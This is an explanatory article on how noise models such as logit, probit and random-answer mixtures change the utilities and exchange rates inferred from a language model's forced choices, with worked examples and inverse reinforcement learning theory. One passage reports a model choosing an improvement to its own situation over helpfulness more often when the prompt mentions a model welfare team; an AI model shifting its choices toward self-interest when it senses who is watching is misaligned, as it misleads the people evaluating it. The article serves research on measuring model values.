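# How the assumed noise model changes conclusions about what a trained model values

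## Inferring values from choices that vary

Researchers can try to infer what an AI system values from the choices it makes. Suppose a researcher asks a language model twenty times to choose between receiving a kayak (A) and receiving a horse (B), and tells it to answer with a single letter. The model picks the kayak fifteen times and the horse five times. The researcher then has to work out from these answers how much more the model values the kayak.

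If a model chooses the kayak in fifteen of twenty questions, we can infer less about its values than one might expect, because quite different models could produce the same count. A model with a mild preference for the kayak and some randomness in every answer could pick it about 75% of the time. So could a model that overwhelmingly preferred the kayak but answered half the questions at random, or one that switched between two firm rankings and had the kayak on top three times in four. If the researcher listed the kayak first in ten questions and second in the other ten, a model that always took the kayak when it came first and chose at random when it came second would also pick it about fifteen times.

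To infer values from a count of choices, a researcher must make an assumption about how choices randomly depart from what the chooser values. This assumption is called the noise model or, in economics, the error structure. A wrong noise model can change the inferred values. Evidence on how much it changes them comes from theorems, simulations, experiments with people and, more recently, measurements on language models.

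### Utilities and forced choices

A utility is a number that represents how much a chooser values an option. Decision theorists derive utilities from preferences that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When preferences over a finite list of options meet both conditions, one can assign each option a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the larger number. Reward is the same idea for an agent that acts over time, such as a robot crossing a room, except that the number represents the value of a whole course of action.

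In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline on forced-choice questions, which allow only the answers "A" and "B". Much later work copies or criticises this pipeline. They wrote 500 short outcomes and asked language models which of two they would prefer, usually ten times per prompt and with the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome so that the predicted choice frequencies came close to the observed ones. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the procedure picked pairs that looked informative and used the fitted utilities to predict the rest. The researchers therefore relied on the noise model both to convert frequencies into utility gaps and to infer preferences for the pairs they skipped from the pairs they asked about.

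### Why some noise model is always present

A theory without noise that gives the kayak the higher utility predicts that the model will pick it every time, so the five answers for the horse have probability zero. According to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), if a chooser is treated as perfectly rational, each choice implies that the chosen option is worth at least as much as the rejected one. The fifteen answers for the kayak then require its utility to be at least the horse's, and the five answers for the horse require the reverse, so the two utilities must be equal. The result would be the same if the model had picked the kayak nineteen times out of twenty, so a deterministic fit discards the frequencies that the researcher collected.

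Taking the majority answer as the preference also relies on a noise model, though an undemanding one. It assumes that the chooser departs from its preference less than half the time. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, test essentially this assumption under the name "weak utility model", alongside a stricter version in which at least nine answers in ten must follow the ranking. If only fifteen answers out of twenty follow the ranking, the stricter version is not met.

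Two things can go wrong here. The first is sampling error. With twenty answers, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 51% to 91%, and more questions would narrow it. The second is that even a million answers, with 75% for the kayak, could not distinguish a mild preference from an overwhelming one mixed with random answers. In statistical terms, repeated answers to one question do not identify the strength of a preference, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. A different kind of data might help. If the model also picked the kayak over a broken pencil only 75% of the time, random answering would start to look like the better explanation.

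Misspecification means fitting data with a model that differs from the process that produced them. Every noise model is probably misspecified to some degree, but a mismatch matters only if it changes the conclusion being drawn.

### Whose choices they are

This kind of inference has at least three uses in AI, and the noisy chooser is not the same in all of them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the noisy chooser is a person who demonstrates a task, and an algorithm searches for a reward under which the demonstration is approximately the best choice. Jeon and colleagues point out that nobody shows the person a list of options. The algorithm has to assume one, typically every path the person could have taken, and a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward worse.

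Developers of language models use the same reasoning to train reward models. People say which of two outputs is better, the developers fit a score to these comparisons, and then they train the language model to produce outputs that score well. The noisy choices come from the human raters, usually many pooled together, so the scores estimate what the raters value. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing the scores with the language model's own values.

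When researchers measure a trained model's own preferences, the language model becomes the noisy chooser. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) explicitly treats a language model this way. It fits a standard choice model to the language model's picks between simulated ways of running a hospital emergency department, each described by two outcomes, and interprets the ratio of the fitted coefficients as the relative weight of the outcomes. Developers do something similar before they release a model. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic ranked tasks by how often its Claude Mythos Preview chose them over other tasks. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also has a section on task preferences.

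The noise models in all three settings come from the study of people, where noise represents things like haste and wandering attention. A language model's answers vary for other reasons, several of which the researcher controls.

### Why a language model's answers vary

The most direct source of variation is token sampling. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows the computed probabilities. If the letters A and B have odds of three to one at temperature 1, they have odds of nine to one at temperature 0.5, so the rate of choosing A rises from 75% to 90% even though the model hasn't changed. (Noise models for choice often have a parameter also called temperature, which describes how noisy the choices are, whatever the cause.)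 Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities they fitted at different temperatures and found correlations above 0.99. These correlations suggest that the ranking is stable, but they are weaker evidence about the size of the gaps between utilities, because a correlation stays the same when every utility doubles.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) always takes the most probable token. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses it and argues that the resulting rankings reflect the model's propensities rather than generation noise. This is only partly convincing, because greedy decoding makes a 51% tendency look identical to a 99% tendency. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) asked each question twenty times at temperature 0, ten times in each order, and report win rates mostly near 0 or 1, which are weak evidence of how strong a preference is.

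A model's answers can vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the load on the server. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and the order affects rounding. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different sums. When a model chooses between two letters, such tiny differences should matter only if the letters are almost equally likely.

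The order of the options is another source of variation, and often a larger one. Wasson and colleagues gave five language models pairs of moral violations at six levels of severity and asked which was worse. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, swapping the order changed either the ranking of moral principles implied by the answers or the way the answers failed to form a ranking. Researchers usually ask in both orders and average the results. This removes position bias (a tendency to choose an option because of where it is listed or how it is labelled) from the average, but it can also hide it. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, report a dilemma on which Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in 20 draws out of 20 under both orders. Averaging the two orders gives each option exactly 50%, the same as for a model that values the two options equally.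 The separate counts for each order show that the letter never changed, but the average does not.

Researchers disagree about what such locked answers mean. Mazeika and colleagues interpret them as a model's way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. Their best example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but took the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. They also found that averaging over the two orders improved predictions of held-out choices across many models. The results of Won and colleagues fit this interpretation less well. When they moved Opus from a subscription client to the raw programming interface and then switched reasoning on, the share of dilemmas with locked answers fell from 61% to 39% to 22%. Meanwhile, an index of how lopsided its choices were, from 0 to 1,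 rose from 0.34 to 0.66 and then stayed about level. If the model had been indifferent, its choices should have stayed near 50%. The reasoning setting may create preferences as well as uncover them, and Won and colleagues do not treat it as showing the model's true values. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that every locked answer reflects indifference.

Wording also affects a model's choices, though how much depends on what changes. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview each of a set of questions 30 times with different phrasings and option orders, and its answers differed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. Framing had a much larger effect. When the model had to choose between an improvement to its own situation and a small act of helpfulness, it chose the improvement 59% of the time under a neutral question and more than 80% of the time when the prompt mentioned Anthropic's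 model welfare team. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) finds that prompts in the imperative seem to make models favour whichever option comes first.

Reasoning before answering adds another source of variation. Each run samples its reasoning token by token, so two runs can raise different considerations and reach different answers, even if each answer follows almost with certainty from its reasoning. This looks more like drawing a new set of priorities each time than like adding a little noise to a fixed utility. Reasoning can also make choices more orderly. Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most attractive, and checked whether a model chose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones against the same alternative. The smallest GPT-5.4 model passed in 25% of cases without reasoning and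 in 58% with it. The same noise model may therefore not suit a language model both with and without reasoning.

### Which option, and by how much

An ordinal conclusion states which option a chooser prefers, while a cardinal one states by how much. Preferences among plain options support only ordinal conclusions, because utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as utilities of 100, 2 and 1. When researchers report the sizes of utility gaps from forced choices among such options, they use a noise model to infer them from how often each option is chosen. The sizes depend in particular on the model's link function, the curve that turns a utility gap into a probability of choosing the better option.

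Suppose a second pair of outcomes splits 95 to 5. A logistic curve makes its utility gap 2.7 times as large as the gap between the kayak and the horse. If the researcher also assumes that the model answers 8% of questions at random, the same curve makes it 3.7 times as large. Whether exchange rates (how many units of one good the chooser treats as equal in value to one unit of another) depend on these assumptions varies with how researchers measure them. Finding the point of indifference by direct comparison requires only the order of the model's preferences. Rates computed from fitted utility curves can also depend on the assumptions used to estimate the size of utility gaps.

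Conclusions about which option a model values more depend less on the noise model than conclusions about how much more it values that option. Given enough answers with a 75% majority for the kayak, any noise model in which the higher-valued option wins more than half the time will rank the kayak above the horse. Uncorrected position bias can still reverse a majority. If the model's values themselves vary, the majority and the average utility can also favour different options. For example, if the model values the kayak 1 unit more than the horse on three occasions out of four, and the horse 10 units more on the fourth, the majority favours the kayak but the average utility favours the horse.

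### Conditions on choice rates

Researchers can test some noise models without fitting any utilities, because the models imply conditions on the choice rates. Suppose option A beats option B at least half the time, and B beats option C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires A to beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

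| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 90% | holds | holds |
| 70% | 80% | 60% | holds | fails |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | fails | fails |

The strong condition holds whenever every option has a fixed utility plus independent noise of the same spread. The gap between A and C is then the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger gap never means a lower rate of choosing the better option. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, call such models "random utility models". Wasson and colleagues use nearly the same name for a much wider class, in which the utilities can vary together in any way from one occasion to the next. Models in this class can violate even the weak condition, as in their example in the last row of the table. A chooser would produce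 that row by ranking A > B > C on 40% of occasions, and B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A on 20% each. Each of these rankings is transitive, so a failure of the weak condition does not show that the chooser is incoherent on any single occasion.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds when adding a third option to a menu does not change the odds between the first two. The model of human choice in Jeon and colleagues has this property because the odds between two options depend only on their rewards. In the earlier example, the odds of choosing the kayak over the horse were three to one. Under this property, adding a second kayak that is just as good and differs only in colour makes the odds three to three to one, and the horse's share drops from 25% to 14%. But a person who wants a kayak three times out of four and does not care about its colour would still choose the horse 25% of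 the time and split the rest evenly between the kayaks, which halves the odds of the original kayak against the horse.

We can't distinguish these choosers using forced choices between two options, because there is never a third option. The difference matters in inverse reinforcement learning because the assumed set of options contains every path the person might have taken, and many of those paths are nearly identical.

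## What logit, probit and other error models make of the same choices

Common noise models differ mainly in where they put the randomness. Some add it to the utility of each option. Others replace a share of the answers with coin flips, or let the preference change between trials.

### Normal noise

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions does not always prefer the same one. He supposed that each sample produces an impression of excellence that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. Suppose the impressions of A and B have normal distributions with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and correlation $r$. Then

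$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the probit model for pairs in its general form.

Thurstone had no independent scale of excellence for checking whether impressions follow a normal distribution, so he defined the scale as the spacing of the samples that makes the distributions normal. This definition can be tested, because the spacing that works for one sample should also work for its neighbours. He reported that a rectangular distribution fits badly, but admitted he had no proof that the normal curve fits best. So the size of a utility gap in a probit fit is partly a matter of definition.

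The general formula has too many unknowns to be useful, since every new pair could have its own correlation. Thurstone therefore simplified it in stages, ending with Case V, which sets the correlation to zero and gives every option the same spread. The utility gap, in units of one option's spread, is then 1.4142 times the normal score of the choice rate. If the spreads were equal but the correlation were 0.75, the same choice rate would imply a gap half as large. The conversions below use the Case V assumptions but measure the gap in units of the spread of the difference between the two impressions, which removes the factor of 1.4142.

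Equal preference rates can also reflect unequal gaps in value when the spread of impressions differs between items. In another Thurstone paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, the spread grows by half from specimen A to B and by half again from B to C. People prefer B to A in 71% of comparisons and C to B in 71%, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Thurstone's later *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* proposes a criterion for deciding whether a set of data requires separate spreads.

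Mazeika and colleagues apply the version with separate spreads to language models. They give each outcome its own mean and variance, treat the draws as independent, and take the mean as the outcome's utility. Chawla and colleagues list Thurstone's model among those that must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the condition can fail when the spreads differ. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 58% of the time, but A beats C only 65% of the time, and the strong condition requires at least 92%. The weak condition still holds, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

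### Logistic noise

Duncan Luce reached a different formula in 1959, and he began with an axiom about choice rates instead of a story about impressions. The axiom was independence of irrelevant alternatives. As McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, explains, it implies that each option has a positive number attached to it and that people choose the option in proportion to that number. If we write the number as an exponential of utility, the probability of choosing option $i$ from a menu is

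$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}}$$

and for two options this reduces to $1/(1+e^{-\beta(u_A-u_B)})$. Economists call it the logit model, and machine learning researchers call it softmax (a language model's token sampling has the same form). For pairs it carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, and in reward learning it goes by Boltzmann rationality.

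One can also derive the logit model in Thurstone's way, by adding independent noise from the same distribution to each option's fixed utility. McFadden proved that this gives Luce's formula only if the noise follows an extreme-value distribution now usually called the Gumbel, where the probability of a value below $t$ is $e^{-e^{-t}}$. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) offers a motivation for this distribution. If a chooser judges each option by the best of many possibilities it might lead to, extreme-value theory suggests noise from a small family of distributions that includes the Gumbel.

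Researchers probably don't choose the logit model for that reason. McFadden recommended it partly because the formula is easy to compute, whereas in 1976 a probit model with correlated noise was impractical for menus of more than four options. Logit is still the usual choice for reward models, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry loss as a standard component of them. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), on matching users with language models, prefers probit because it combines well with Gaussian process priors and gives better estimates of uncertainty. These are good reasons for a statistician to choose a model, but they are not evidence about how choosers make errors.

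Reward learning has a separate argument for the logit formula. Jeon and colleagues imagine a person who settles for options that are good enough, earning on average $\epsilon$ less reward than the best available option would give. Many patterns of choice have this average. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the researcher assumes the most spread-out pattern, because a more concentrated one would build in information that the researcher does not have. For any menu, the logit formula gives that pattern, and $\epsilon$ determines $\beta$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, $\beta$ goes to infinity and the person always picks the best option. At $\beta=0$ the choices are uniformly random, and a negative $\beta$ describes someone who tends to pick the worse options.

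For paired comparisons, this argument supports less than it seems to. When two rewards differ by $d$, the average shortfall is $d$ times the rate of choosing the worse option, so fixing the shortfall also fixes the choice rate, and maximizing entropy adds nothing. The logit model makes the further assumption that one $\beta$ holds for every pair. If the shortfall is 0.1 in each pair, the person picks the worse option 10% of the time when the gap is 1 and 5% when the gap is 2, which correspond to $\beta$ values of about 2.2 and 1.5. A single $\beta$ does follow if the researcher constrains only the average shortfall over all the questions, but that is a different assumption about the person.

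The rationality parameter $\beta$ also sets the scale of the utilities. The formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the utility gap, so doubling every utility and halving $\beta$ leaves every choice rate unchanged. The temperature is $1/\beta$, and the spread of the noise plays the same role in a probit model. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting $\beta$ or the spread to 1. Betancourt points out that this works for a single chooser, but researchers can't do it separately for each chooser and then compare their utilities, because noise can differ between choosers. If language model P has fitted utilities twice as far apart as those of language model Q, P may care twice as much or may answer half as noisily. Adding a constant to every utility also leaves the choice rates unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

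The logit model makes a testable prediction about chains of comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the model's requirement that log-odds add along a chain, which means the odds multiply. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds of A over C are nine to one, or 90%. An equal-spread probit model predicts 91%, which is almost impossible to tell apart from 90%. If both rates are 95%, logit predicts that C will be chosen over A once in 362 choices, and probit predicts about once in 2,000. These predictions differ by a factor of more than five, but a researcher would need thousands of answers to detect the difference.

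### A fixed share of random answers

Under both curves the error rate falls towards zero as the gap grows. People make some mistakes however obvious the answer is, so *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) combined the logit model with a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Economists call such random answers trembles. If the chance of a tremble is $\alpha$ and $F$ is the link function,

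$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{\alpha}{2}+(1-\alpha)\,F(u_A-u_B)$$

If 10% of answers are random ($\alpha$ = 10%), half of those are right by chance, so the choice rate can approach 95% but never exceed it.

Papers describe this adjustment in different ways, which makes their numbers easy to misread. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, has separate settings for $\beta$ and for the probability $\epsilon$ that a teacher's answer is flipped. Flipping 5% of answers has the same effect on choice rates as randomising 10% of them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the 2017 paper gives no reason for choosing 10%, and considers a version that estimates the share from the data.

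Chawla and colleagues include trembles for a different reason. Language models often decline to choose between two options, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may state that they are picking at random. This fits the formula less well than wandering attention does, because the formula uses the same $\alpha$ for every pair. If a model picks at random mainly in hard cases, its $\alpha$ depends on the question.

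### Preferences that change between trials

In a random parameter model, the noise affects the preference and not the utilities of the options. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, use the example of a gamble that pays 60 dollars with a probability of 10% and 1 dollar otherwise, against 5 dollars for sure. Under a standard family of utility functions, a person whose risk aversion is 0.19 is indifferent, and anyone more risk averse prefers the sure payment. An additive-error model gives the person one level of risk aversion and adds noise to the utility of each option. A random parameter model instead draws a new level of risk aversion on every trial, and the person takes the gamble whenever it falls below 0.19. If the noise is logistic with precision $\lambda$, the typical level is $\omega$ and the level of indifference is $\omega^*$,

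$$P(\text{gamble})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(\omega-\omega^*)}}$$

A 75% rate of choosing the sure payment now implies that the person's typical risk aversion is $1.10/\lambda$ above 0.19. The log odds are the same as in a logit model, but here they measure a distance on the scale of risk aversion, not a gap in utility. The researcher needs at least one more pair, with a different point of indifference, to find both $\lambda$ and $\omega$.

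Random parameter and additive error models also make different predictions when one option is clearly better. In a random parameter model, a person choosing between a sure 6 dollars and a sure 5 dollars never takes the 5, because no level of risk aversion favours it. An additive error model gives the 5 some probability. Real people sometimes do take the worse option, so a researcher using a random parameter model may have to add a tremble, which is a small chance of choosing at random. Additive error models can wrongly imply that a more risk-averse person will choose a gamble over a safer option more often.

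A mixture model also redraws the preference on each trial, but from a short list of distinct utility functions. In the version that Chawla and colleagues fit to language models, the chooser first draws component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then chooses by a logit rule with trembles:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{A,k}-u_{B,k})}}\right]$$

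They argue that this suits language models because developers train them on text by millions of authors with incompatible values, then on feedback from many annotators who may also disagree. If each component has firm preferences, a 75% rate of choosing the kayak mostly reflects how often the chooser draws a component that favours kayaks.

McFadden observed that Thurstone's model can describe either one person who draws a new utility function on every trial or a population of people with fixed but different utility functions, each of whom chooses once. Both produce the same choice rates. The population description is often more natural for pooled human raters. Thurstone thought it was safe to assume normal noise for a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

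### The red bus and the blue bus

The earlier second-kayak example, in which adding a kayak lowered the horse's share, is a version of the best-known objection to the logit model. In the usual version, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. The logit model now predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, but it is more sensible to expect half to keep driving. (Betancourt notes that the logit prediction could be right if the extra bus shortened waiting times, but then the red bus would be more than a repainted copy.) McFadden credits the objection to Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960, and illustrates it with two bicycles and a pony.

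Switching to normal noise does not help if the noise is independent and has the same spread for every option. The three options are then interchangeable, so each again gets a third of the choices. McFadden shows that the problem affects every model in which choice rates depend only on the options' average utilities. Giving each option its own variance, as Mazeika and colleagues do, does not generally solve the problem either. Their model still draws noise independently for each option, so a repainted bus gets its own draw and adds a second chance that a bus will rank highest. Trembles don't help, because random answers are also spread over all the available options.

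Logit overstates how many commuters give up the car when a second, nearly identical bus is added. A probit model avoids this error if it lets the noise on similar options be correlated, so that on a day when a commuter dislikes buses, both buses lose to the car. Random parameter models avoid it for much the same reason, since a single draw of the commuter's tastes applies to both buses. A mixture of logits avoids it to the extent that each component strongly favours either the car or the buses. Suppose half the draws favour the car over a bus by 99 to 1 and the other half favour a bus over the car by 99 to 1. Each component obeys the logit formula, but adding the second bus lowers the car's overall share only from 50% to about 49%.

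Similarity between options can also cause problems in paired comparisons. If the red bus is slightly cheaper, almost everyone will prefer it to the blue bus, but a person torn between the car and the blue bus will probably still be torn between the car and the red one. A model with additive errors of the same spread cannot produce this pattern. Under such a model, the near-unanimous preference for the cheaper bus implies a large utility gap, so the cheaper bus should also beat the car almost every time.

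### Converting choice rates into utility gaps

Inverting the link function gives the utility gap that a choice rate implies. At choice rate $p$, the gap is $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a logit model with $\beta=1$ and the normal score $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ for a probit model.

| Choice rate | Logit gap | Probit gap | Logit divided by probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.63 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
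| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.24 |

The ratio in the last column rises from 1.63 to 2.24, so the two models differ by more than their units, and multiplying every probit utility by the same number cannot make them agree on both moderate and near-certain choices. If the utilities are rescaled to match at 75%, the logit gap at 99.9% is still 37% larger than the probit gap. The gaps differ because the logit model has heavier tails. In that model, each extra 2.3 units of utility cuts the error rate roughly tenfold once errors are rare. The normal curve in the probit model falls faster and faster, so a small extra gap explains a large drop in errors.

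Near-certain choices also give the least precise estimates of the utility gap. Thurstone warned that observed rates of 99% and 55% do not deserve equal weight. With the same number of answers to each question, the standard error of the gap is about three times as large at 99% as at 55% under probit, and five times as large under logit. If a language model gives the same answer in all 20 trials, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is infinite under both noise models. The fitted utilities then depend on the language model's other choices and on how the fitting procedure limits large values.

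The link between reward and choice rate can also be linear, so that each extra unit of reward raises the choice rate by the same amount. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) includes reinforcement learning experiments in which the true link was linear. Most of the algorithms that assumed a logistic link performed much worse there, because the rewards they learned, explicitly or implicitly, differed from the true ones.

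### One exchange rate under several noise models

Suppose a chooser saves ten people over one person from the same group in 99% of trials, and saves members of group X over an equal number from group Y in 75% of trials. We want to know how many lives in Y the chooser values as much as one life in X.

To answer, we need to assume how utility grows with the number of lives. Let the utility of saving $N$ people be $a \ln N + b$, where the slope $a$ is the same for both groups and $b$ depends on the group. Write $g(p)$ for the gap that the noise model assigns to choice rate $p$. The choice between ten lives and one gives the slope, because $b$ cancels within a group:

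$$a \ln 10 = g(0.99)$$

With equal numbers, the $\ln N$ terms cancel instead, which gives the difference between the groups:

$$b_X - b_Y = g(0.75)$$

If one life in X is worth $R$ lives in Y, then $a \ln R = b_X - b_Y$, and so

$$R = 10^{\,g(0.75)/g(0.99)}$$

For logit the exponent is 1.10/4.60, or 0.239, and $R$ is 1.73. For probit it is 0.67/2.33, or 0.290, and $R$ is 1.95. If the model includes trembles, or random answers, we have to remove them first. With 1% random answers, half a percentage point of each option's share is due to chance. Removing it changes the odds behind the 99% rate from 99 to 1 to 98.5 to 0.5, or 197 to 1, and the logit gap rises from 4.60 to 5.28. With 2% random answers, the odds are 98 to 0, so the gap is infinite.

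| Noise model | Gap for ten lives over one | Gap for X over Y | Lives in Y equal to one in X | Predicted rate of saving two over one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.49 | 0.25 | 3.24 | 65% |
| Probit | 2.33 | 0.67 | 1.95 | 76% |
| Logit | 4.60 | 1.10 | 1.73 | 80% |
| Logit, 1% random answers | 5.28 | 1.11 | 1.62 | 83% |
| Logit, 2% random answers | infinite | 1.13 | 1 | 99% |

Every row reproduces the two observed rates exactly, so we cannot use the data behind the exchange rates to decide which one is right. In the last row, the slope is infinite, so the chooser always intends to save the larger number and prefers X to Y only when the numbers are equal. Near this limit, the estimate is very sensitive to the share of random answers. It is 1.54 with 1.5% random answers and 1.41 with 1.9%, and with more than 2% the model cannot produce a rate of 99%.

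Doubling $\beta$ changes both gaps by the same factor, so the units do not affect the exchange rate $R$. The choice of noise model still matters because the shape of the tails does not cancel when one of the two choice rates is in the tail and the other is not. The scale cancels only if the noise is equally large in both kinds of question. If comparisons between groups were twice as noisy as comparisons of numbers, the logit estimate of $R$ would rise from 1.73 to 3.0.

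Asking more questions can distinguish between the noise models in the table. They predict different rates of saving two people over one (last column), though a mismatch with the observed rate could also mean that utility is not logarithmic in the number of lives. Asking about 1,000 lives against one can reveal trembles. The plain logit model predicts about one error in a million on that question, but if 1% of answers are random, about one in 200 will be wrong.

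A better design avoids the tails. Suppose the researcher estimates the slope from choices between saving two lives and saving one, and the chooser saves the two in 80% of trials. The exchange rate is then 1.73 under logit, with or without 2% random answers, 1.74 under probit and 1.78 under the linear link. All four curves are close to proportional between 75% and 80%, so the choice among them hardly matters. Published exchange rates for language models are therefore more trustworthy where the choices were moderately divided than where they were nearly unanimous.

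A single-utility logit fit can misstate the values of a chooser that switches between two utilities, even when its choice rates are moderate. For example, a chooser might value one life in X as much as five in Y on 77% of occasions, and one life in Y as much as five in X on the other 23%, with the same slope and logit noise as before. It would also save ten lives over one in 99% of trials, two over one in 80%, and one in X over one in Y in 75%. The single-utility fit would estimate that it values one life in X as much as 1.73 in Y, although it never values the two groups at close to that rate. A choice between one life in X and two in Y would distinguish the two models, because the single-utility model predicts that the chooser saves the one in X 43% of the time and the mixture predicts 67%.

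## What can be proved about rewards inferred under a wrong noise model

Worked examples can show that a wrong noise model distorts the inferred values, but not which mistakes are harmless whatever the chooser values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies exactly which mistakes are harmless for the standard models. The chooser moves between finitely many states. In each state it takes an action, the environment's dynamics set the probabilities of the next state, and the move earns a reward. A discount factor sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Boltzmann model makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*}$, where $Q^*$ is the expected total discounted reward if the chooser takes that action and acts optimally afterwards.

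### What "robust to misspecification" means

A behavioural model is a function that turns a reward into a policy. Suppose the chooser has reward $R^*$ and follows model $g$, while the researcher assumes model $f$. With unlimited data the researcher learns the policy $g(R^*)$ and settles on some reward $R_H$ that would produce the same policy under $f$. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one:

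$$f(R_1)=g(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;R_1\equiv R_2$$

The definition also requires that $f$ and $g$ differ, that $f$ leads to a reward equivalent to the true one when $f$ is correct, and that $f$ can explain every policy $g$ produces.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Two rewards meet the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one if they rank all policies in the same order. If the chooser faces a single menu, a policy is a lottery over the options, and a reward ranks lotteries by their average utility. An inferred reward then meets the weaker standard if it identifies the right best option, but it meets the stricter one only if its utilities are right, apart from their unit and zero point. Conclusions about how much more a chooser values one thing than another therefore require the stricter standard.

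The proofs rest on a lemma. If $f$ is robust to $g$, then there is a function $t$ that maps each reward $R$ to an equivalent reward $t(R)$, such that $f$ produces the same policy from $t(R)$ as $g$ does from $R$. The converse also holds if $f$ works when it is the correct model. So one can find every $g$ to which $f$ is robust by listing all functions $t$ that map each reward to an equivalent one, and applying $f$ after each.

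Under the stricter standard, three kinds of change to the reward are harmless, alone or combined: multiplying it by a positive number, moving it between earlier and later steps in a way that changes every policy's total by the same amount (potential shaping), and redistributing it among the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

### Why the Boltzmann model survives a wrong temperature

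Potential shaping and redistribution leave a Boltzmann policy unchanged. The only harmless alteration that affects it is multiplying the reward by a positive constant, which has the same effect as changing $\beta$. Inference with a Boltzmann model therefore remains sound if the assumed temperature is wrong, but under the stricter standard it allows no other error in the noise model. The true temperature may even depend on what the chooser values, provided it is the same in every state.

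The weaker standard, which requires only the right optimal policies, allows many more errors in the noise model. The Boltzmann model meets it whenever the true model gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely. This condition holds for probit noise with equal spreads, trembles spread evenly over the actions, and a temperature that differs from state to state. It fails when a chooser's values vary in such a way that the option they prefer most often is not the one with the highest average utility.

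Fitting the wrong noise model can give the right ranking but the wrong utility gaps. Suppose a chooser gives A, B and C utilities of 2, 1 and 0, follows a logit rule with $\beta=3$, and answers 10% of questions at random. Offered all three, it picks A 88.9% of the time, B 7.6% and C 3.5%. A logit fit that ignores the random answers ranks the three correctly, but makes the gap between A and B more than three times the gap between B and C, although the true gaps are equal. Under the fitted utilities, a lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C has a higher expected utility than getting B for sure, whereas under the true utilities it has a lower one.

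Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning also use the maximal causal entropy model, in which the chooser balances reward against keeping its actions unpredictable. Rewards inferred with this model still meet the stricter standard if the assumed weight on unpredictability is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way.

### Why assuming perfect optimality is robust to nothing

If the researcher assumes that the chooser is perfectly rational, the only information in a policy is which actions it takes in each state. With three actions and two states, there are only 49 possible patterns of actions but infinitely many ways to rank policies, so the optimality model fails the stricter standard even when it is correct.

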